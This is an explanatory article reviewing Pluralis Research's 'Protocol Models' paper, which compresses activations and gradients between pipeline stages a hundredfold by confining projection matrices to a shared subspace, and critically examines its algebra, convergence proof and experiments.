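# The Pluralis Research "Protocol Models" paper on model-parallel training over slow internet links

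## Why splitting a model across the internet is hard

*Protocol Models*, posted on 2 June 2025, is a paper about training large language models on computers that communicate over ordinary internet connections. Its authors, Sameera Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam Ajanthan, Gil Avraham, Yan Zuo and Alexander Long, work at Pluralis Research, which Long started in December 2023. Large models normally train inside a datacenter, where the links between machines can carry 100 gigabits a second (Gbps). A home connection might carry 80 megabits a second (Mbps), 1,250 times less. The paper's central claim is that the data passing between machines can be shrunk up to 100-fold without harming the training, so that a model with billions of parameters learns as well over 80 Mbps links as over 100 Gbps ones.

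*Protocol Models* had been retitled *Subspace Networks* by the time of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract and the subtitle, *Scaling Decentralized Training with Communication-Efficient Model Parallelism*, stayed the same. The new name describes the method, which confines what the machines send each other to a small shared subspace. The old name came from a larger company plan, which explains why Pluralis took on such an awkward form of the problem.

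Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposed "Protocol Learning", in which many participants pool their computers to train one model and receive shares in it. The shares are worth little if somebody can copy the finished model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. Long therefore defined a "Protocol Model" as one that parties who do not trust each other can train together, and whose full set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, nobody can ever extract. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, put the second property at the center of the company's program. That property rules out any scheme in which each participant holds the whole model. Dividing the layers among participants is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because participants could still pool their pieces. The June 2025 paper addresses the communication problem but does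 not address extraction.

The plan also matters for AI governance. Long's "No-Off Problem" is that no single party could halt a model trained this way. Epoch AI noted in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind training in datacenters.

### What crosses each link

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) enters as a list of numbers, which each layer transforms in turn. The length of the list is the model's width, d.

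Training is usually split across machines with data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, reads different text, and computes a weight gradient, which is the direction to adjust each weight. The machines then average their gradients. This gives every participant the weights and limits the model to what the smallest machine can hold. Ramasinghe (2025), in the blog post *Beyond Top-K*, put the limit for one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, at around 400 million parameters. Settings that use less memory would fit more, but far fewer than 100 billion.

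Pipeline parallelism divides the layers instead. The first machine holds the first few layers, the next machine holds the next few, and so on. Each group of layers is called a stage. In the forward pass, each stage runs its layers on its input and sends the results, called activations, to the next stage. The last stage compares the model's prediction with the real text. In the backward pass, each stage sends activation gradients to the previous stage, which indicate how that stage's output should have differed. Each stage uses these to compute the gradients for its own weights. Each link therefore carries activations in one direction and activation gradients of the same size in the other.

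That size is easy to work out. Take one sequence of 1,024 tokens, a width of 4,096, and 16-bit numbers:

1,024 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8 MiB, or about 67 megabits, per boundary in each direction.

Sending one such sequence's data one way across a stage boundary takes about 0.84 seconds at 80 Mbps and 0.67 milliseconds at 100 Gbps. At 80 Mbps, a batch of 32 sequences, the paper's default, takes about 27 seconds each way at every boundary. Scheduling can keep the stages busy on different sequences at once, but the 80 Mbps link still can't carry more than about 1.2 sequences a second.

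Longer texts and higher precision increase the delay. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 4,096-token sequences and 32-bit numbers. One activation is 67 megabytes and takes about five seconds to send at 100 Mbps, and a forward pass through all 32 layers takes around three minutes. An RTX 3090 gaming card would finish its share of the computation in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds, so it would spend about 99% of its time waiting.

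Data parallelism is also slow over internet links. Epoch AI estimates that naive data-parallel training of a 671-billion-parameter model over 60 Mbps uploads would take 5,000 years. But data-parallel machines can communicate less often. Epoch AI cites DiLoCo, a method in which each machine takes up to 500 training steps alone before it exchanges anything, with only a small loss in quality. A pipeline cannot do this, because the second stage cannot start on a sequence until the first stage's output arrives. The remaining remedies are to give each machine more work per number sent or to send fewer bits.

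### The square-cube law

Making models larger partly provides the first remedy, because computation grows faster than traffic. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) simplified a pipeline stage to the multiplication of two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ steps but produces only n² numbers to send. They named this the square-cube law. In a transformer, the architecture *Protocol Models* uses, the amount of text does not grow with the width d, so most of the computation grows with d² and the traffic with d. Doubling the width doubles the time each transfer takes but gives the machine about four times as much computation.

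Ryabinin and colleagues checked this on V100 datacenter GPUs with 500 Mbps links and one layer per GPU. They measured how much of the time the GPUs were busy:

| Layer size | Width | No added delay | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 82.1% | 60.2% |

Greater width nearly solves the problem for a model as wide as GPT-3 over a 500 Mbps link, but Pluralis has 80 Mbps links in mind, which are over six times slower. A transformer layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights, and a forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token. For the 1,024-token sequence at width 4,096, that is about 0.41 trillion operations. If the GPU sustains 30 trillion operations a second, it finishes the layer in about 14 milliseconds and then waits 840 milliseconds for the transfer, about 60 times as long. Width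 alone would close that gap only at around d = 250,000, some twenty times the width of GPT-3.

Stacking 60 layers on each machine would also keep the GPUs busy, but it would use the memory that splitting the model was supposed to save. Memory is already tight at GPT-3's width, where Ryabinin and colleagues had to move part of the training state off the GPU to fit their comparison runs. Faster GPUs don't help either, because they finish sooner and wait longer for data. In a test with ordinary transformer layers, 400 T4 GPUs processed 8.8 samples a second out of a possible 19.3, while 56 much faster A100s processed 8.0 out of a possible 25.1. Both fleets were already compressing their traffic to 8-bit numbers.

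By the same rough numbers, compressing the data tenfold would cut the transfer time to 84 milliseconds, still six times as long as the computation. Compressing it a hundredfold would cut the transfer time to 8.4 milliseconds, and the link would no longer slow the GPU down.

### Why ordinary compression fails

Model-parallel training could try many compression methods from data-parallel training. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, which can shrink 16-bit numbers at most 16-fold. Top-K keeps only the largest K percent of the numbers and sets the rest to zero. Low-rank methods replace a big matrix with the product of two thin ones. These methods work fairly well on weight gradients, because the gradients are highly redundant and the machine can save whatever compression drops in one step and add it to the next.

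Activations are harder to compress than weight gradients. In *Does compressing activations help model parallel training?*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two in BERT-Large, a 24-layer language model. A few directions accounted for most of the weight gradient, but the activations spread almost evenly over all the available directions, so a low-rank method can discard little without losing information.

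The other reason is that errors travel. When a machine distorts a weight gradient, the damage stays in that one update. When a stage distorts its activations, the next stage computes on the distorted input, adds a distortion of its own and passes both along. The same happens to the activation gradients on the way back. Ramasinghe and colleagues put a bound on this backward error. Suppose each layer can stretch a signal passing back through it by at most a factor ν, and each compression adds a fresh error of size at most e. After one layer the error is at most e. After two it is at most e + νe, after three e + νe + ν²e, and over m layers the sum comes to

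total error ≤ e(ν^m − 1)/(ν − 1).

With ν = 1.1, the error bound is about 11e for 8 layers and 201e for 32, so it grows nearly eighteenfold when the depth quadruples.

This is an upper bound, so actual errors may grow more slowly. It assumes that every layer stretches the error by the maximum amount and that all the errors point the same way, but real errors may partly cancel. If ν is below 1, the sum levels off; at 0.9 it never passes 10e, however deep the model. The bound also covers only the absolute size of the error. Layers that stretch the error will often stretch the true gradient too, so the error may grow much less relative to the gradient. Experiments are needed to determine whether compression actually ruins training.

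The borrowed methods mostly did poorly in earlier experiments. Bian and colleagues trained BERT-Large with compression in its last 12 layers, then scored it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The average score was 82.9 without compression and 51.6 with Top-K, which cut traffic to about a tenth. Compressing the first few layers did more harm than compressing later ones, as expected if errors accumulate from layer to layer.

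However, they also tried an autoencoder, a small learned component that compressed each activation from 1,024 numbers to 100 and expanded it again on arrival. That model scored 83.0, no worse than the original. So compressing activations roughly tenfold need not hurt if the model is trained with the compression in place, at least in the later half of a fairly small model.

In *Activations and Gradients Compression for Model-Parallel Training*, Rudakov, Beznosikov and colleagues (2024) compressed both the activations sent forward and the gradients sent back at three boundaries between parts of a model. Keeping only the top 10% of values lowered a small image classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 91.9%, and they considered 10% the practical limit. GPT-2, a language model, tolerated much less compression when they fine-tuned it. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose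 from 21.0 without compression to 33.3 at the top 20% and 74.5 at the top 10%. Saving the dropped values for the next round, which works for weight gradients, did not improve the image classifier's accuracy, perhaps because the next batch contains different examples to which the saved values don't apply.

They found that gradients tolerate less compression than activations. The image classifier kept 92.1% accuracy with activations cut to 2 bits and gradients at 8, but fell to 82.7% with both at 4 bits. The version trained with only the top 10% of values also came to depend on the compression, and its accuracy dropped to 75.9% when they switched compression off at test time. These were small models with only three compression points, and neither team tried anything near 100-fold compression. But keeping the top 10% more than tripled GPT-2's perplexity, so the same method is unlikely to work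 with the top 1%.

Pluralis made its own first attempt in spring 2025 with the workshop paper *Beyond Top-K* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers treated the activations as a table with one row per token and dropped the columns with the smallest values overall, instead of selecting individual entries as Top-K does. They reasoned that, because every later computation works on combinations of those columns, losing the weakest ones would do less damage than removing entries throughout the table. They tested this on an eight-layer model over eight GPUs, with three of the seven links limited to about 80 Mbps. Training kept pace with the uncompressed model when they dropped columns to remove 90% of the data, whereas Top-K in both directions made training diverge even when it removed only about 10%.

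But training with compression ran only about twice as fast as training without it. In a blog post that May, Ramasinghe called this "not sufficient", because the method cut traffic only tenfold while internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than datacenter links. *Protocol Models* appeared within weeks and claimed a hundredfold reduction.

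## How the compression works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's list of d numbers. Each computes a contribution and adds it to the list, and the path that carries the old list forward is a skip connection. The output of layer l is therefore a running sum:

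X = PE + TE + A₁P₁ + H₁Q₁ + … + AₗPₗ + HₗQₗ

PE and TE are the position and token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token's place and identity before the first layer. Aᵢ and Hᵢ are the internal results of layer i's attention and feed-forward parts. Pᵢ and Qᵢ, the projection matrices, are the last weight matrices in those parts, and they turn each result into d numbers that can be added to the running sum. Llama-style models also use normalization, but they apply it only to the input of each part, so it doesn't change the running sum.

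Ramasinghe and colleagues' method relies on the fact that multiplying a row vector by a matrix produces a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. If the rows of every projection matrix lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, then so does each layer's contribution, and so does the sum of those contributions, however many layers there are. It then takes only k numbers to describe everything the layers have added to a token.

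Ordinary training doesn't confine the rows to a common subspace. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore pick a subspace at random, initialize the projection matrices inside it and keep them there. They don't constrain the other matrices, so a layer can still read all d numbers and compute at full width, but what it writes back has to lie in the subspace. The final layer is exempt because its output doesn't have to cross a link.

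### Sending activations forward

Let U be a d × k matrix whose columns span the subspace, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Every machine holds a copy. For any row x in the subspace, xU gives its k coordinates, and multiplying those by Uᵀ (U with rows and columns swapped) gives x back. The sending stage subtracts the embeddings, multiplies by U and transmits the result. The receiving stage reverses the steps:

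sent: Z = (X − PE − T_fixed)U

rebuilt: X = ZUᵀ + PE + T_fixed

T_fixed is the untrained part of the token embeddings, explained below.

Suppose a toy model has width 2 and its subspace is the line through (1, 2), so k = 1 and U is (1, 2)/√5. A token's fixed embedding is (5, 1), and the layers so far have added (3, 6), so its activation is (8, 7). The sender subtracts (5, 1) and transmits the single number (3 × 1 + 6 × 2)/√5 ≈ 6.71. The receiver multiplies 6.71 by (1, 2)/√5, gets (3, 6), and adds (5, 1) to recover (8, 7).

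At the scale of the main experiments, d is 4,096 and k is 40, a compression ratio of about 102. One 1,024-token sequence in 16-bit numbers shrinks from 8 MiB to

1,024 × 40 × 2 bytes = 80 KiB.

At 80 Mbps, sending the compressed data takes about 8 milliseconds instead of 0.84 seconds. Multiplying by U takes about 0.34 billion operations, less than a thousandth of the layer's forward computation.

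The embeddings need separate treatment because they don't lie in the subspace. Each machine can work out the position embeddings for itself. (In models that encode position inside the attention computation, as Llama does, there are none to subtract.) The token embeddings are harder, because they depend on the text and normally change throughout training. Ramasinghe and colleagues tried forcing the whole embedding table into the subspace, but the model then learned less well. They split it instead:

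TE = T_fixed + T_S

T_fixed is a full-rank table that every machine stores at the start and that training never changes. T_S is trainable but stays in the subspace, and its starting value is T_fixed UUᵀ, the part of T_fixed that already lies there. The compressed activations can therefore include the embeddings from T_S without any extra data. The receiving stage also needs the sequence's token IDs to look up their fixed embeddings, which adds 4 KiB at four bytes per token. The drawback is that training can adjust each token's embedding in only 40 directions instead of 4,096.

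### Sending gradients back

In the backward pass, a stage sends back GU instead of G, the activation gradient for X, and the previous stage rebuilds GUUᵀ.

The projection drops the part of G outside the subspace, G(I − UUᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. This part is generally not zero, because later layers multiply X by unconstrained matrices, so G can point in any direction. Ramasinghe and colleagues write that G is fully recovered, GUUᵀ = G, which is false in general. They use the dropped part to adjust the subspace during training, and it would be zero if the recovery were complete.

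The dropped part turns out not to matter for the weights, however. Because the rows of Q lie in the subspace, Q equals BUᵀ for some matrix B with k columns. The gradient that passes back through Q into the feed-forward part is GQᵀ, or GUBᵀ. The dropped part would have contributed

G(I − UUᵀ)UBᵀ = G(U − U)Bᵀ = 0,

because UᵀU is the identity. In the toy model, suppose G is (4, 3). The sender transmits (4 × 1 + 3 × 2)/√5 ≈ 4.47, and the previous stage rebuilds (2, 4), so (2, −1) has gone missing. If a row of Q is (3, 6), the true gradient gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 30, and the rebuilt one gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30.

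The dropped part of the gradient also could not have changed Q itself, except by pushing Q's rows out of the subspace, which the method forbids. The skip connection would have carried it further back, but only to more projection matrices in the same subspace and finally to the embeddings, whose trainable part is also in the subspace. The dropped part therefore could not have reached any weight through the constrained matrices, and compression does not alter the gradients for the permitted changes to the weights.

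### Keeping the weights in the subspace

The compression depends on the projection matrices staying where they started, but AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, would move them. AdamW keeps a running average M of each weight's gradient and another, V, of the gradient squared. It moves each weight in proportion to M/√V, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

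Dividing each entry by its own √V changes the direction of the update. If a row of Q in the toy model keeps getting the gradient (2, 4), then M is (2, 4), V is (4, 16) and the update is (1, 1), which is off the line through (1, 2). Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore replace V with its average along the row, here 10, which makes the update about (0.63, 1.26), still on the line. Weight decay also keeps the row on the line, because it only shortens the row. So if Q starts in the subspace and receives projected gradients, it stays there without further correction. The optimizer loses some flexibility, since all 4,096 weights in a row of Q now share one step size.

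The same method doesn't work for the attention projection matrix P. Its gradient also passes back through the first feed-forward matrix, which is unconstrained, so the gradient points partly outside the subspace. P therefore gets ordinary AdamW updates, and after every step the machine projects it back into the subspace by replacing P with PUUᵀ. On a 2-billion-parameter model spread over eight A10G GPUs, this projection added about 0.05 seconds to a forward pass of 4.61 seconds, or roughly 1%.

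The subspace itself also moves, though slowly. At the last compressed layer, Ramasinghe and colleagues measure how much of the gradient falls outside it, averaged over K training steps:

L = (1/K) Σ ‖G(I − UUᵀ)‖²

A large value means that the loss would fall faster if the activations could move in directions that U excludes. If C is the average of GᵀG, then L is a constant minus the trace of UᵀCU, and its gradient with respect to U is −2CU. The direct solution would be to jump to the k directions in which the gradients are largest, but abrupt changes can disrupt training. They take a small step instead:

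U_new = U + 2η(I − UUᵀ)CU

Here η is the step size. The factor (I − UUᵀ) removes any motion that would only rearrange the axes within the same subspace. QR decomposition then makes the columns of U perpendicular and of length one again. This is gradient descent on the Grassmann manifold, the space of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The update runs about once every 500 iterations, and every machine then receives the new U. At these sizes U is 320 KiB and takes about 33 milliseconds to send at 80 Mbps. Accumulating C takes more work, but by a count of operations it adds only around 3% to the computation of the one machine that does it.

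When U changes, the old projection matrices and the trainable embeddings don't lie exactly in the new subspace. The machines would have to project them onto it, which changes the model slightly, or else the reconstruction would have a small error. The paper describes sending out the new U but doesn't describe this projection.

Storing T_fixed on every machine takes memory. With eight H100 GPUs and the 2-billion-parameter model, Ramasinghe and colleagues measured about 400 MB of overhead per machine, which was 4.0% of the total at sequences of 8,000 tokens and 0.6% at 24,000. A table of 50,000 tokens at width 4,096 takes 410 MB in 16-bit numbers, so the table probably accounts for nearly all of the overhead. They report that the overhead stays at 400 MB for longer sequences spread over more machines, but in their longest case, 65,000 tokens over three workers, memory use rises from 78.19 to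 79.62 GB, a small increase of 1.43 GB, or 1.8%.

### What "lossless" means

While U stays fixed, the receiving stage gets exactly the activations that the sending stage computed, apart from rounding. The gradients for permitted weight changes are also exact. Because the links add no error, none builds up from layer to layer as it does with Top-K or quantization. Pluralis' *Research Foundations*, a later web page about the method, limits the claim to being lossless "with respect to the backpropagated gradient signal". This fits the algebra better than a claim that G is fully recovered. The updates can still differ slightly from those of the same confined model trained over fast links without compression, because AdamW's step sizes depend on squared gradients, which would include the dropped part if nothing were compressed.

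The claim also doesn't cover how confinement limits the model compared with an ordinary one, which is the method's main drawback. Of the roughly 12d² weights in each layer, the two projection matrices hold 5d², or about 84 million at width 4,096. Confined to 40 directions, they have about 0.8 million free parameters. Everything the layers pass on about a token's context must also fit into 40 numbers until the final layer. If two passages leave a token with the same 40 numbers, later layers can't distinguish the passages from that token alone, although they can still use the other tokens through attention.

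Losslessness also depends on how strictly an implementation confines the weights. If the activations lie in the subspace, multiplying them by UUᵀ changes nothing, so removing that step from the trained model should do no harm. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, removed it from their own version of the method, using models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters and compression of four to eight times. The loss rose by 3.4 to 8.3, and in several runs it ended up worse than random guessing. Activations in their version evidently strayed outside the subspace, and compression was discarding part of them. The fault may lie in the reimplementation and not in Pluralis' code, but the result shows that an implementation can easily fail to be lossless in practice.

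### Does rank collapse justify the constraint?

Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the constraint should cost little because projection matrices become nearly low-rank by themselves. Their measure is the stable rank. Any matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values σᵢ are the amounts of stretching. The stable rank is

Σσᵢ² / max σᵢ²,

which is 1 if a single direction does all the work and d if all d directions contribute equally.

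*Protocol Models* reports that the stable rank of the projection matrices fell sharply during training in an ordinary eight-layer model with 2 billion parameters. In another run, the stable rank of these matrices' gradients stayed below about 5. The released weights of Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi models also had very low stable ranks relative to the maximum. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in feed-forward projection matrices trained with AdamW, but the newer Muon optimizer gave higher-rank weights.

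The observation seems sound for AdamW, but a matrix with a low stable rank can still use many directions. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 uses a hundred directions, but its stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. Keeping only the largest direction would discard about half of the sum of its squared singular values.

The proposed explanation is shaky too. It depends on the gradients staying in one fixed subspace, so that weight decay gradually erases the part of the weights outside it. By the paper's formula, that part shrinks as exp(−ηαt), where η is the learning rate, α the weight decay and t the number of steps. With the paper's settings of η = 0.0003 and α = 0.01, halving it takes about 230,000 steps, so a sharp early fall in stable rank more likely comes from a few dominant directions growing than from the others shrinking.

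A bigger gap in the argument is that the matrices can each have low rank without sharing the same subspace. If each of the 16 projection matrices in an eight-layer model used just five directions that no other matrix used, together they would need 80, twice the 40 available. Ramasinghe and colleagues state that the subspaces must be small when taken together, but the stable ranks of separate matrices can't establish that.

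Measurements of the activations themselves are more relevant and less encouraging. Janson and colleagues trained an uncompressed 150-million-parameter model and subtracted the token embeddings from the activations at seven stage boundaries. About 250 of the 1,024 directions accounted for 99% of the squared magnitude of what remained, which would justify fourfold compression, not a hundredfold. However, they used the Muon optimizer, so the result may differ with another optimizer, and the model may or may not need the directions with little squared magnitude.

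When Janson and colleagues let each boundary learn its own subspace, the subspaces ended up 53° to 72° apart on average. Two random subspaces of 128 dimensions, the size they used in a neighboring test, would be about 72° apart, so the subspaces at opposite ends of the model were almost unrelated. But nothing in the training encouraged the subspaces to align, so this doesn't show that forcing them to align is harmful.

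The random starting subspace further undermines the rank-collapse argument. A random 40-dimensional subspace captures on average only about 1% of the squared length of any given direction in 4,096 dimensions. It can't be the subspace that ordinary training would have produced, and small steps every 500 iterations won't quickly move it there.

A better reason to think a random subspace could work is that the directions a model uses are largely arbitrary, since the unconstrained matrices can learn to read from whatever directions the projection matrices write to. If the constraint applies from the first step, the choice of subspace may matter much less than its size. Janson and colleagues found some evidence for this with their method, which compresses activations without constraining the weights. At fourfold compression, a frozen random subspace gave a validation loss of 3.167 and a learned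 one gave 3.156, compared with about 3.13 without compression. Whether 40 directions out of 4,096 are enough is a separate question, and rank collapse gives little guidance on it.

### The convergence proof

Ramasinghe and colleagues also offer a proof that confining some of the weights doesn't harm convergence. It treats plain gradient descent on a smooth loss f, with a projection back into the subspace after each step. The proposition states that after T steps with step size η, the smallest squared gradient so far satisfies

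min ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2(f(W₀) − f\*)/(ηT),

where W₀ is the starting point and f\* the lowest loss that the constraint allows. As T grows, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the full gradient would have to vanish.

A two-variable example contradicts the proposition. If f = w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² and w₂ is held at 0, the gradient is (2w₁, −2). Its squared length is 4w₁² + 4, which never falls below 4. But starting from w₁ = 1 with η = 0.5, the proposition implies a squared length of at most 0.04 after 100 steps. The error is that the proof multiplies an upper limit on the length of each step by a negative number without reversing the inequality.

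Replacing the full gradient with its component in the allowed directions repairs the standard argument and gives the same bound. The confined model then settles, at the usual rate, at a point where no permitted change improves the loss to first order. This result covers only plain gradient descent in a fixed subspace, not the modified AdamW or the moving U. It also doesn't establish how good the final point is. In the example, the confined run settles at a loss of 1, while an unconstrained run would reach 0.

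## What the experiments measured

Ramasinghe and colleagues claim "no convergence degradation", which could mean that the compressed pipeline processes text as fast as a datacenter, learns as much from each training step, or produces an equally good final model. The experiments provide good evidence of equal speed, weaker evidence of equal learning per step, and evidence of equal final quality only for one fairly small model.

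Most of the experiments used the same model, a Llama 3-style transformer with eight layers, a width of 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters. Each layer ran on its own A10G, a datacenter GPU with 24 GB of memory, and each training step used 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With k set to 40, the compression ratio was about 100. The researchers simulated the slow links by drawing a bandwidth for each pass from a normal distribution with a mean of 80 Mbps and a standard deviation of 16 Mbps.

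### Speed

In the main experiment, Pluralis researchers trained the model for 12 hours on each of three datasets and measured its perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

| Run | Links | OpenWebText | BookCorpus | WikiText | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80 Mbps | 925.19 | 108.85 | 601.84 | 36.12 |
| Compressed | 80 Mbps | 46.75 | 17.63 | 23.01 | 592.41 |
| Uncompressed | 100 Gbps | 47.22 | 18.35 | 23.08 | 602.57 |

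Compression made training over the slow links 16 times faster and brought it within 2% of the datacenter speed. The perplexities in the top row are high because that run processed only a sixteenth as much text.

The paper doesn't specify whether the speeds are totals for the pipeline or averages per GPU, so it's hard to tell how much text the models trained on. If they are totals, 12 hours at 592 tokens a second comes to about 26 million tokens, or 780 training steps. If they are averages per GPU, the eight GPUs together processed about 205 million tokens in 6,200 steps.

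The per-GPU reading seems more likely. At 0.84 seconds per uncompressed sequence each way, a pipeline that alternates between forward and backward passes could process about 610 tokens a second, and Aboudib and colleagues measured a total of 609 with a very similar model on eight A10Gs. A total of 36 would be strangely slow, while 36 per GPU would give a total of about 290. The perplexities also support the per-GPU reading. Aboudib and colleagues' slow run reached a perplexity of about 196 after 26 million tokens, and the same model over 10 Gbps links reached about 47 after 325 million. They trained on C4, a collection of web text, so the comparison is rough, but 47 on OpenWebText looks like the result of hundreds of millions of tokens. The 4.61-second forward pass that Ramasinghe and colleagues timed fits neither reading. If it covered a full batch and the backward pass took twice as long,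 the total would be about 2,400 tokens a second.

The 12-hour runs were very short. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, training makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 40 billion tokens for this model. The runs covered at most about 0.5% of that.

In their largest experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on C4 over real long-distance links. They used 64 L4s, which are low-end datacenter GPUs, in eight cloud machines across four regions of North America, Europe and Asia. Each of the 32 layers formed its own stage, and no two consecutive stages were in the same region, so every stage boundary crossed a link of 60 to 350 Mbps. The compressed run matched, and slightly beat, a run inside a single region with links of 16 to 27 Gbps. Without compression, the four-region run was 13 times slower.

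This is the best evidence on speed, because the links had real delays and fluctuations. It's still some way from training on home computers, because rented cloud machines rarely drop out and these all had the same GPUs. Two GPUs also split each stage's weights, which creates heavy traffic that the method doesn't compress. The two GPUs in each pair were presumably in the same machine, because fetching the missing half of a layer at 60 Mbps would take about half a minute. Pluralis used GPUs in people's homes only in later public runs, which its *What is Agora?* describes.

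The paper gives no token count for the 8-billion-parameter run, but the run probably used well under 160 billion tokens, which would be twenty per parameter. Processing that many would take 64 L4 GPUs more than 11 days even at their peak rate of about 121 trillion operations a second each, and over a month at a more realistic third of the peak.

Ramasinghe and colleagues also measured the speed of inference, which means running a trained model without updating it. Compression made the 2-billion-parameter model almost 100 times faster at 80 Mbps and about three times faster at 100 Gbps. They conclude that even datacenters would benefit from compression.

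The threefold gain is hard to explain. For compression to triple the speed, transfers must have taken up at least two-thirds of the running time. By the earlier rough numbers, a 1,024-token sequence takes 14 milliseconds to process in each layer and 0.67 milliseconds to send over a 100 Gbps link, so removing all the transfers would save about 5%. Perhaps the software moved large arrays slowly, or the links ran well below 100 Gbps. Aboudib and colleagues, who compressed the traffic 128-fold by a different method, found no gain in training speed at 800 Mbps or above.

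The hundredfold gain at 80 Mbps probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chat. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, each link carries only 8 KiB of uncompressed data per token, which takes 0.8 milliseconds at 80 Mbps. A 50-millisecond delay between distant machines would add far more time, and compression can't reduce it. The gain is more relevant to processing long prompts or serving many users at once.

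### Learning per step

Constraining the projection matrices changes the model, so a compressed run could match a datacenter's speed and still learn less from each step. Plots of loss against training steps test for this, because link speed doesn't affect them.

Ramasinghe and colleagues made such plots for the 2-billion-parameter model on C4, with several batch sizes and context lengths (the number of tokens in each sequence). The compressed model's loss was about as low as the uncompressed model's throughout, and sometimes lower. Its advantage grew with larger batches and longer contexts. These are training losses, but C4 is so large that almost all the text in a short run is new to the model, so training loss is a reasonable guide to performance on unseen text.

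They also doubled the depth from 8 to 16 layers, which brought the model to about 3.5 billion parameters. The deeper model didn't fall behind the uncompressed one, and neither did the 32-layer model in the four-region experiment. This agrees with the algebra, because if each link added an error, the deeper model should have fallen behind. The result is also mildly encouraging about the constraint itself, since a deeper model has to fit the contributions of more layers into the same 40 numbers. The 16-layer runs put two layers on each A100, a faster GPU, and the uncompressed run over slow links then lagged slightly less, as the square-cube law predicts.

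Two further experiments removed parts of the method. The model learned more slowly without the split into fixed and trainable token embeddings. It also did worse when the researchers kept the subspace fixed, and that gap was still growing near the end of training, which they take as a reason to keep updating the subspace. But if the choice of 40 directions matters more as training goes on, the harm from having only 40 may grow too, and a short run would not show most of it. At one update every 500 steps, the 12-hour runs would have updated the subspace only about 12 times, or once if the reported speeds are totals.

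The most useful missing experiment would vary k. All the reported comparisons at this width use 40 directions, so they don't show whether 40 is ample or barely enough, or whether 200 would give a better model for five times the traffic.

Ramasinghe and colleagues compared their subspace method with three other kinds of compression, Top-K, low-rank approximation and quantization, using an eight-layer model on WikiText. They aimed for 100-fold compression with each, but quantization could reach only 16-fold. None of the three converged, while the subspace method kept up with the uncompressed model.

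That rules out borrowing these methods from data-parallel training at such extreme ratios. But the comparison leaves out two more serious competitors, Bian and colleagues' autoencoder and Pluralis' own column-dropping method, which had both worked at about tenfold compression. Both might fail at 100-fold, but the paper doesn't establish that.

### Final quality

The only run near the Chinchilla length used a smaller model, with 640 million parameters and about 12 billion tokens, or 19 tokens per parameter. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained the compressed and uncompressed versions for the same number of steps:

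| Run | C4 perplexity | BookCorpus perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, slow links | 12.53 | 12.67 | 22,000 |
| Uncompressed, fast links | 12.61 | 12.79 | 22,500 |
| Uncompressed, slow links | not trained | not trained | 871 |

The researchers didn't train the third version because they estimated it would take over 200 days. At 871 tokens a second, training on 12 billion tokens would take about 160 days, which is still impractical.

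This is the strongest evidence that the constraint needn't do much harm. Serious damage from confining the weights should be visible after 12 billion tokens, but the compressed model came out slightly ahead. However, the paper doesn't give the model's width or confirm that k was still 40, and the compression ratio depends on both. Janson and colleagues used a width of 1,536 for a 500-million-parameter model. At that width, 40 directions would mean 38-fold compression, and 100-fold compression would leave only 15 directions.

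The paper also describes the run as eight workers using fully sharded data parallelism, in which the machines divide the weights for storage but each one runs every layer. It doesn't explain where the compressed pipeline links were in this setup. It labels the C4 perplexity from this run as validation, though elsewhere it describes all its C4 results as training losses, and it doesn't specify whether the BookCorpus result comes from a separate training run. Other researchers would have to guess at several settings to repeat the comparison, though these gaps don't mean that it is wrong.

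The paper also measures quality only by perplexity and reports no downstream benchmarks, such as tests of reading comprehension or common-sense reasoning. Two models with the same average perplexity can differ on particular skills, and a narrow channel between layers might hurt some skills more than others. The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds either, so readers can't judge how much the results would vary by chance.

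In an outside test, Janson and colleagues trained their own version of the method on 20 tokens per parameter. Its final validation loss was 8 to 15% higher than the uncompressed model's, at compression ratios of only four to eight. The activations in their version did not stay within the subspace, which may account for some of the difference.

### Does the constraint act as a regularizer?

The compressed model had the lower perplexity in all five comparisons on held-out text. Ramasinghe and colleagues suggest that the constraint may work as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training text and so helps it predict new text.

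The differences are mostly tiny. For the 2-billion-parameter model they are 0.3% on WikiText, 1.0% on OpenWebText and 3.9% on BookCorpus, and for the smaller model 0.6% on C4 and 0.9% on BookCorpus. With one run of each kind, any single difference could be due to chance, especially in the 12-hour runs, which ended while the loss was probably still falling quickly. It is a bit more persuasive that all five differences go the same way, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent.

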